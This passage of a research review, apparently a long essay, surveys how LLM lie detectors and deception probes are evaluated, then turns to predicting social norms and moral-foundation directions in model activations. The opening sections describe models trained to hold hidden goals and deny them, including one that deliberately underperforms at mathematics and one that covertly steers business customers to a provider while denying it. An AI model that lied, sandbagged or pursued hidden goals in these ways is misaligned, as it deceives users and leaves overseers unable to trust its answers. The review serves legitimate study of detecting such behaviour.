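Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison with animals to distinguish a reflex from a strategy. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be using a strategy to make its owner believe something false, or it may have a reflex, having just learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is obviously sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has a reflex, and no particular wish for Alice to believe anything.

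Role-play is harder to classify. In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who wants to conceal a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, so it seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

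Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen was false but may have been sincere. By contrast, a single sentence telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters it played in the honesty test.

A model can also say something it knows to be false without deceiving anyone. In another test, a user asked a question about viruses and said the right answer would help build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so deliberately.

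*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four ways researchers look for evidence of strategy: changing the model's incentives, reading its written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its later actions, and probing its activations. Probing can't provide the labels for testing a probe. Written reasoning can be good evidence when a model openly states a plan to deceive, but Smith and colleagues note that using it for labels mislabels every unstated deception as honest.

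Researchers have also considered testing for known falsehoods instead of deception. They would not have to establish that the model intends to deceive, but they would still have to determine what it believes and whether a fictional character's statements count as falsehoods.

### Whose belief counts?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, answer the question about characters by stipulation. A model lies, on their definition, when it contradicts what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. If it plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, that is a lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user can be misled whatever the model's reason for saying something false.

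Ying and colleagues had made the opposite choice for their pretend-to-be-dishonest prompt. They labelled the *true* statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A detector that is perfect by one standard would therefore misclassify every such case by the other.

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them in the role of characters such as astrologers and medieval physicians. Many existing probes seemed to separate the truths from the falsehoods in Llama 3.3 70B, but they could have done so by detecting the prompt, because the truths all came with the ordinary assistant's prompt and the falsehoods with a character's. When the researchers placed both truths and falsehoods after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438.

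To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers wrote questions for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, if asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model might answer "(13)" or "[11]". All the earlier probes scored below chance except one that generally gave inverted results. The probes were apparently responding more to whether an answer followed the instruction than to whether it was true.

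A new probe, trained partly on examples in which the true answer disobeyed the prompt, scored 0.976 on the characters' answers and 1.000 on the formatting test. The researchers designed the training data to prevent the mistake that the formatting test checks for, so the perfect score is unsurprising and the result for the characters is more informative. But on one model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for such confusions and still scored 0.171 on the characters' answers, so there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

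The same ambiguity affects claims about intention. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, tested them on ten deception datasets, and concluded that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. Jayabahu objects that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions may only have learned to detect which instruction the model received. In one check, such probes could still distinguish the instructions when the model's response stated no answer and so could not have been a lie.

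*AgentDecept* (2026) divides deception into falsification, concealment and equivocation, so its definition at least covers misleading statements that aren't false. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of Gemini models at work, but caught only 56.8% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. It therefore detected signs of falsification that another model could pick up from the text, not Gemini's beliefs or intentions.

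### Models trained to lie

Some researchers try to ensure that statements labelled as lies really are lies by training a model to have a secret and deny it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained this way may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence automatically. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs their statements were supposed to contradict.

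So they trained 13 models of their own and looked for each model's hidden belief in its written reasoning and in other tasks. One model had learned that the user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine *allée*, which suggests that the belief affected more than its answers about the user's gender. In tests of this kind, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as if they held the intended belief 78% of the time.

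Two existing detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but scored only 0.52 and 0.50 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that this is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something already requires some way to detect the lie.

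*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes a similar weakness in the detectors tested on an earlier benchmark. They often failed when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie.

More recent results are better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", regardless of intention. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly states it, the model says it once the researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, nearly all labeled using only the conversation or well-known facts, and tested them on models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues.

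In these tests, the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so the text alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. On five of the eight models, the probes distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997, which is good evidence that they respond to something about the model itself. The probes may not be necessary for this, because asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two replies worked about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the main probe).

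The probe achieved an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was at fault, because the model did not necessarily believe in that conversation that it had the hidden goal. When they included an example of the deliberate underperformance, the score rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but without independent evidence of what the model believed, a low score could equally mean that the probe had failed to detect a lie.

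Another model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If honesty depends on what that character believes, the probe classified nearly all of the denials to free users correctly, but if it depends on what the model as a whole believes, the probe missed nearly all of those lies.

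## What replaces the answer key when the concept is a social norm?

Whether it is appropriate to laugh during a job interview depends on what people in a society accept, so a researcher who needs an answer key has to ask them. People give different answers, so the researcher also has to decide whose answers to count and how to combine them.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses people's average rating of each of 555 everyday scenarios as the answer key. Each scenario combines one of 37 behaviours, such as flirting or belching, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus ride or a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

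The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants' own ratings came as close. Three models from later in 2025 did nearly as well:

| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
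| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers while the models could use decimals.

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. This is possible because the percentage is a squared correlation, which doesn't change when every rating shifts by the same amount. A model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would still explain 100% of the variance.

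GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 against a human average of 7.72. The later models' ratings for this scenario were all within 1.13 points of the human average. But all four models overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the cinema, by 1.5 to 3.0 points, and underestimated how acceptable they find mumbling there, by 2.1 to 3.0. Across all the scenarios, pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

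Some of this overlap arises because every model is compared with the same survey averages. If the average for a scenario is too low by chance, every model's estimate will seem too high. But the averages typically had a standard error of about 0.3, which is too small to explain shared errors of two or three points. Strimling and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as speculative. Films and books may exaggerate romance in cinemas, and the models may rate mumbling badly because of its general reputation, even though it is the considerate way to talk during a film.

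In the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, Häggström (2025) finds the models' success especially striking because the test defines the right answer by what people say, which ought to favour people. Häggström also warns against concluding that the models will behave well, since knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it.

### People and models had different tasks

The test favours the models in one respect, because they had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Suppose five people rate a behaviour 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so a prediction of 5.3 misses by only 0.3, while four of the five people miss by 1 or 3. Yet the person who answered 2 may not have made a mistake. The more people disagree, the worse most of them score, even if they all know exactly what the average is.

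Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the comparison is still meaningful, because people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared norm rather than stating a personal taste. Their argument has some merit, since people who enjoy belching generally know they shouldn't do it in church. But someone who gives a low rating to flirting in a bar could be reporting a stricter community's norm or simply disapproving.

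A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed most of the doubt by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behaviour were either right or wrong, even though they were asked for the population's average.

However, different people made different errors, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate. The models' errors recurred across runs and across models, so averaging across models helped little. The most accurate estimates came from combining people with models. If five models replace a panel of human raters and all agree that mumbling at the cinema is rude, they may all be making the same mistake.

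### When the average describes nobody

Suppose four people rate a behaviour 0, 0, 9 and 9. A model that predicts the average, 4.5, gets a perfect score, even though nobody's rating is close to that. The same prediction would also score perfectly if the ratings were 4, 4, 5 and 5, where nobody feels strongly. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to ask the model to predict the whole distribution of ratings and measure how far its prediction is from the actual distribution.

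Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition for systems that predict disagreement, with two such measures. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each answer. It suits categories that have no order. For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points one would have to move the predicted ratings to turn them into the actual ones. If half of people answer 0 and half answer 9, four possible predictions score as follows:

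| Prediction | Error in the average | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half answer 4, half answer 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone answers 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Half answer 1, half answer 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Half answer 0, half answer 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third prediction correctly shows two opposed camps and places each only one point off. It therefore scores better than the first prediction on the Wasserstein distance, but no better on the Manhattan distance.

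Splits like this do occur. In one of the competition's datasets, four annotators (people who label texts for researchers) judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4.

One way to get a distribution of answers from a model is to ask it the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as if they came from different people. Another is to ask it how people's answers vary. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated. Four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.97, but when each question was asked 500 times, the spread of the answers poorly matched the spread among people. Asking the models for the standard deviation, or for the share of people who would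 choose each rating, generally worked better. The best method depended on the model; for example, GPT-5 estimated the shares well, while GPT-3.5 estimated them badly.

The two methods also measure different things. A model that gives the same answer every time may still have learned that people disagree, just as someone with firm views on tipping may know that others don't share them.

Assigning the model a different persona for each answer is a third option, but it may not produce enough variety either. In *AI as Respondent* (2026), models took on the profiles of real survey respondents and rated descriptions of families. They gave higher ratings to much the same families as people did, but their ratings varied less (a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people) and differed less between subgroups.

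### Whose judgements go into the key

Even a perfect prediction of the distribution is only correct for the people in the sample. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews research on why annotators disagree. Annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with how toxic they find a text, including texts in African American English. Community members label gang-related language differently from academics. If the researcher takes a majority vote and academics outnumber community members, the community members' interpretation disappears from the answer key.

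Some disagreement is noise, though. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that reproduced the full spread of labels would therefore reproduce some carelessness along with the differences of opinion.

A system can predict how each annotator will answer instead of predicting one distribution for everybody. The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe included this as a separate task. Xu and Jurgens describe a related method, jury learning, which predicts individual annotators' votes and lets the user decide who sits on the jury. The people running a forum for teenagers and those running a newspaper's comment section could then apply different standards of toxicity, and each group would have to say whose standard it was using.

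The groups have to be relevant to the judgement. Xu and Jurgens warn against assuming that individuals share the average view of their demographic group. They cite research in which moral values had more influence than geographic or cultural background on what people found offensive.

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, had 11 models estimate what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour. They compared these estimates with those of specific groups within a sample of 100 Americans, and concluded that the models' estimates were closest to those of younger and wealthier people.

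The evidence that the models are closer to younger people is stronger than the evidence that they are closer to wealthier people. All 11 models were closest to an age group under 40. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three were closest to people earning less than $30,000. The human annotators also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so the income result could partly be luck. Galarnyk and colleagues treated the most common answer in each group as that group's view, and acknowledge that this hides variation within the group.

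The choice of annotators can matter a great deal for individual items without changing which model ranks first. *Whose Gold?* (2026) scored model judges separately against different populations of annotators. It reports that the populations disagreed substantially about particular items, but that small leaderboards did not show this disagreement.

Predicting that people will disagree is also a different skill from predicting which side will have the majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests both on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. If a share *p* of annotators call a post hateful, the variance of their labels is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when they split evenly. If 20% call it hateful and a model predicts 80%, the model gets the variance right, at 0.16, but the majority judgement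 wrong. The paper therefore also measures the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

On the texts that divided people most, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers had a smaller gap than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In 40 cases that the researchers read, the reasoning-trained models' responses usually focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat models' responses discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. These models date from early 2025 or before, but training on questions with one right answer could plausibly make a model worse at recognising when a question has no single right answer.

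### When the model and the label differ

Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at about 2, while the human average was 7.9. Its rating may have been based on a student with a novel under the desk, while the participants pictured a textbook. The rating may therefore be right as a judgement about reading a novel under the desk, even though it is wrong as a prediction of how Americans would answer.

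Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give three possible explanations for a difference between a model's label and a human's: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and instructions allow more than one defensible answer. Comparing the model with a single human label can't show which explanation applies. So Nakamura and colleagues, doctoral students in political science, labelled texts from 14 published studies themselves and had 13 models label them using the same written instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's *α*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

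The students' agreement with one another depended heavily on the concept. It was 0.73 for whether a text was about fiscal policy and −0.02 for whether it used emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another mainly about the texts the students disagreed about.

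Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they rewrote the instructions for one concept, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students.

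But people and models can struggle with the same texts even when only one answer is defensible, just as people disagree about difficult sums that have one right answer. Clearer instructions can also produce agreement by stipulating an answer to an open question. If the survey had specified "reading the textbook in class", the models and the participants would probably have agreed, but about a narrower norm.

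### Which mug?

Norms also affect how people understand ordinary requests. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one mug is clean and two contain old coffee. The speaker probably wants the clean one, because people normally drink from clean mugs. If the speaker is clearing up after a party, the same words probably refer to the dirty ones. To choose the right mug, the listener needs to know the social norm as well as the physical fact of which mugs are dirty.

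The researchers built their test, SNIC, by writing 120 scenes of this kind and asking 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most, and generated 9,000 variations of them. Given only a description of the scene, the best model, GPT-4.1, chose that object 57% of the time, and the average for all 12 models was 44%. When the prompt also listed the norms and described the scene in formal logic, GPT-4.1 scored 99.6%. Adding the logic without the norms made little difference. Most of the other models were small, with no more than 14 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

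Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models could follow the norms but hadn't learned them well enough to apply them unprompted. The answer key makes this hard to establish. Depending on the norm, people chose only the "correct" object in just 31% to 65% of responses, and in many others they chose it along with another object. We can't compare these figures directly with the models' scores, because people could choose several objects. But given how people responded, some of the models' "errors" seem to have been reasonable interpretations. The list of norms may have helped partly by revealing which consideration the test would reward. Scoring the models against the full range of people's choices would better show how much the models misunderstood.

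### Norms in other countries

Most of these answer keys come from Americans. Dillion and colleagues also tested two models on a survey of family values in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's estimates of national averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama 3.3 70B's had one of 0.50. GPT-4.1's average squared error was between 0.25 and 0.31 in its five best countries, which included the United States, and between 0.59 and 0.84 in its five worst, which included Denmark and Japan. These figures are not directly comparable with the correlations above 0.9 for the American scenarios, because the questions also differed.

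In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the answer key, the host should put it aside to open later. Each model either chose between two options or gave advice in its own words. Two other models then compared that advice with the documented norm.

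When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time but recommended it in their own words only 58% to 75% of the time. Guessing explains part of the gap, since it gets half of the two-option questions right. Still, a multiple-choice score could make a model's advice look better than it is. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) also objects to relying on multiple choice, and proposes comparing people's and models' written solutions to the same dilemma.

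If the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. In all three models, it changed the activations least when the country was the United States. The models seem to default to an American setting when the prompt doesn't name a country.

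When the prompt named Indonesia but falsely stated that people there open gifts immediately, the models usually based their advice on that claim. Across all the scenarios, false statements like this reduced the share of advice that matched the documented norm to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen.

To find out whether the models had lost the correct information, Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from using the false statement while they processed the rest of the prompt and wrote their answers. In a sample of scenarios, the share of matching advice rose from 18% to 58% for Llama and from 14% to 67% for Gemma, about the same as when the prompt contained no false statement. This is almost to be expected, since blocking a sentence everywhere is much like deleting it. The more informative result is that blocking the statement in only four to six middle layers achieved 73%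 of the effect in Llama and 86% in Gemma. The models took in true and false statements at about the same depth, and apparently did little to check either against what they knew about the country.

A test that recorded only the final answers would have made these models look ignorant of norms they could often apply. But it isn't clear that they should always have ignored the statement. The answer key comes from an online atlas of cultural profiles, and Arif and colleagues treat its descriptions as preferences that vary within each country. Their annotators checked that the scenarios matched the profiles, but not that the profiles were accurate. Someone who tells a chatbot that her relatives in Jakarta open presents straight away may well be right about them, even if the profile of Indonesia describes a different custom.

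## Do models' internal moral concepts match theories of human morality?

People distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Opening a present at the wrong moment breaks a convention, but most people would say that stealing one is wrong whatever the local custom. Psychologists have competing theories of what people treat as morally wrong, and researchers have begun to compare those theories with directions in language models' activations.

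### Several foundations, or only harm

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Kicking a dog violates care, and urinating on a grave violates sanctity. The theory also predicts a split between the "individualizing" foundations of care and fairness, which protect individual people, and the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. According to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), liberals tend to put the individualizing foundations first, while conservatives weight all five more equally.

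Evidence that people's moral foundations split into individualizing and binding groups is mixed. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) analysed questionnaire answers from 11,496 people. A five-foundation model fitted the answers poorly, but a model with seven foundations, arranged in those two groups, fitted well. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) found only weak support for the two groups among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. The study used a newer questionnaire that divides fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute) and places proportionality in the binding group.

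The main rival theory is that all moral judgements are judgements about harm. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm as the perceived damage an intentional agent does to a vulnerable victim. On this view, people condemn flag-burning because they see a victim, perhaps the nation or its soldiers.

### Building a direction for care

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five original foundations in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They tested two versions of each model, a base version trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions.

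They began with one-sentence vignettes that psychologists had written to illustrate violations of each foundation. In one care vignette, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, for a total of 1,325. About a sixth of these described breaches of mere convention. To get a direction for care at a given layer, the researchers calculated

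*v* = (average activations for care vignettes) − (average activations for convention vignettes)

and scaled *v* to length 1. A new text's score is *v · h*, where *h* is its activations. Suppose each set of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for care and (1, 5) for convention. The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.8, −0.6). A text with activations (3, 1) would score 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

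The convention vignettes serve as a control because they also describe people doing things that others disapprove of. If the researchers had subtracted the average for neutral sentences instead, the direction might have represented only rule-breaking.

The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. They kept only posts with a single, confident label, and gave the models the text without the label. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, posts about the foundation tended to score higher than control posts, so further training did not create the directions. But the differences were small. The median AUROC across the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. An AUROC of 0.56 means that a post about loyalty would outscore a control post only 56% of the time.

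Even these figures are probably a little high, because for each model and foundation, Yu and colleagues reported the layer that best separated these same posts, leaving out layers where the control posts scored higher. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the control posts scored higher in a third of layers on average. Yu and colleagues also call the control posts "Social Norm" posts in some places and "non-moral" in others. If the posts had no moral content, this test doesn't show that the directions distinguish morality from manners.

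### What the features respond to

A direction built from averages may combine several things. To separate them, Yu and colleagues used existing sparse autoencoders for four of the models. They picked the ten features most similar to each foundation's direction at each layer they examined, and found the web texts that most strongly activated those features. GPT-5.1 then described what the texts had in common. Five people checked the descriptions that mentioned a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

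Some features fit their foundation well. One care feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to graphic suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating a rabbit alive. Other features are harder to interpret as moral concepts. One authority feature is for polite, expert-sounding answers and responded to advice about clutter, and another is for job titles such as "assistant professor". A fairness feature concerns the quality of evidence in studies. Yu and colleagues also cite a care feature for emotional distress, but their list describes that feature as about organisational management and assigns it to authority.

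Features like these could be part of a moral concept, because a model needs to recognise authority figures to judge whether somebody has wrongly defied one. But they could equally represent a topic or a tone of voice.

### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

To find out whether the models use the directions, Yu and colleagues added them to or subtracted them from the activations while the models answered the newer moral foundations questionnaire, which asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well statements describe them. They calculated each model's average rating from the probabilities it gave to the five answers. The changes were up to 20% of the activations' typical length and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

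In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose steadily as the researchers added more of its direction and fell as they subtracted more. They had searched every layer for the steepest steady response, so steering worked in at least one layer in each of the 68 cases. Steering with the ten features had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of the 20 cases where the researchers tried both. The features therefore influence the answers to some degree, whatever they represent.

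Agreeing with more statements raises the score for any foundation, and Zakharin and Bates found a general tendency of this kind in people's answers. A direction that made a model more agreeable would produce the same pattern. The main steering results can't rule this out because they cover only each direction's effect on its own foundation.

A further experiment provides better evidence. Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, about values such as tradition and benevolence. They subtracted each model's average rating to remove any general tendency to agree. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%), where chance would give about half. The cases are not independent, because two of each model's six scores are averages that include some of the others. The theory also predicts that the models would become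 more liberal on a question about political views, but only 4 of the 14 did.

### Collapse, isolation and integration

Yu and colleagues mainly compared each foundation with a control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) focuses on how the foundations' directions relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, on three models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about a foundation from 32 neutral sentences matched for topic, length and structure. The probes were nearly perfect on new pairs, but were tested on only eight pairs per foundation.

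A linear probe's weights define a direction, and the study compared these directions by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a · b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three possible results:

- *Collapse*: the similarities are close to 1, so the model has one direction for moral content in general and doesn't distinguish the foundations.
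- *Isolation*: the similarities are close to 0, so the model distinguishes the foundations but its directions for them have nothing in common.
- *Integration*: the similarities are in between, so the directions are distinct but share a component.

These are the similarities in the eighth of the smallest model's 16 layers:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
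| **Care** | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **Fairness** | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **Liberty** | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| **Loyalty** | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| **Authority** | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine similarity between the six directions is 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. If each direction were the sum of a part shared by all six and a part perpendicular to everything else, the shared part would make up 26% of its squared length. The directions are far from identical, but they overlap much more than random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which are almost exactly perpendicular.

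To check whether the method itself created the common part, Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013 when each probe had its own matched set of neutral sentences, but 0.53 when they all used the same set.

It is less clear what the common part represents. Moral violations are upsetting as well as wrong, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part might reflect emotional charge. The six foundations are also all kinds of moral concern, while the comparison concepts have little to do with one another. Probes for six other related concepts, such as kinds of food, might share a component too. The low figure of 0.013 therefore shows that the method does not always produce a common part, but it does not show that moral concepts are unusual in having one.

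Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's agony. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4.4% for uninvolved foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests much of the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of the rest probably reflects writing style, because the dilemmas read like stories and the other sentences did not.

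### Little sign of the predicted split

If models followed the predicted split, directions within a group would be more similar than directions from different groups. In the table above, the average similarity is 0.265 within groups (counting liberty as individualizing) and 0.260 between them.

Reblitz-Richardson compared this difference with the difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten distinct splits, because choosing any three foundations gives the same split as choosing the other three. Even if the predicted split had ranked first, the *p*-value would have been 1/10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could not have given a significant result in favour of the theory. Still, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth in any layer of the smallest model, and a test with more foundations could hardly have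 turned that ranking into support for the theory.

Yu and colleagues used pairwise comparisons of Reddit posts and also found no such split. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, and sanctity was usually far from the rest. Reblitz-Richardson's similarities fit this pattern fairly well. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in all three layers for which the paper gives the full table, though by as little as 0.03.

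Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity often fall into the same cluster, which seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' findings on sanctity. But in those three layers, the two are less similar than the average pair. They may be grouped together because neither is close to anything else, which would be consistent with Yu and colleagues' findings.

The missing split shouldn't count as an error by the models, because Wild and colleagues barely found it in people, and the newer questionnaire groups half of fairness with loyalty and authority. A model that does the same may be reflecting how people talk about deserving a reward.

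### What the two designs can support

Yu and colleagues tested more models, used text that people had written and labelled, and intervened on the activations. Their results support the claim that models have directions that weakly track how people label moral text and affect questionnaire answers. The results provide less evidence about whether the foundations are separate. Yu and colleagues conclude that models divide morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions", but in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the standardised distance between loyalty and authority was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

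Reblitz-Richardson's matched sentences and non-moral probes show more clearly how the directions relate, though only in one family of models. In the study's steering tests, adding a foundation's direction shifted the model's text towards that foundation. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with adding a random direction, and describes the result as preliminary.

The studies also calculate directions differently. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering with probing, and their result held when the texts were matched. It suggests that Yu and colleagues' method is better suited to testing influence and Reblitz-Richardson's to detecting a concept. The choice of method also affects how similar the foundations' directions appear. In the first layer of the smallest OLMo model, their average similarity was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences between averages.

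Neither study settles the dispute between the two psychological theories. Yu and colleagues present separate directions as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct foundations. But someone who thinks all moral judgement is about harm can accept that cruelty and flag-burning are different subjects and that a model can tell them apart. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review by supporters of the harm theory, accepts that the theory can be combined with lists of different moral concerns. Reblitz-Richardson's common part might itself be perceived harm. A researcher could test this by having people rate how harmful each violation seems and checking whether the common part varies with those ratings within each foundation.

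### When language models write the examples

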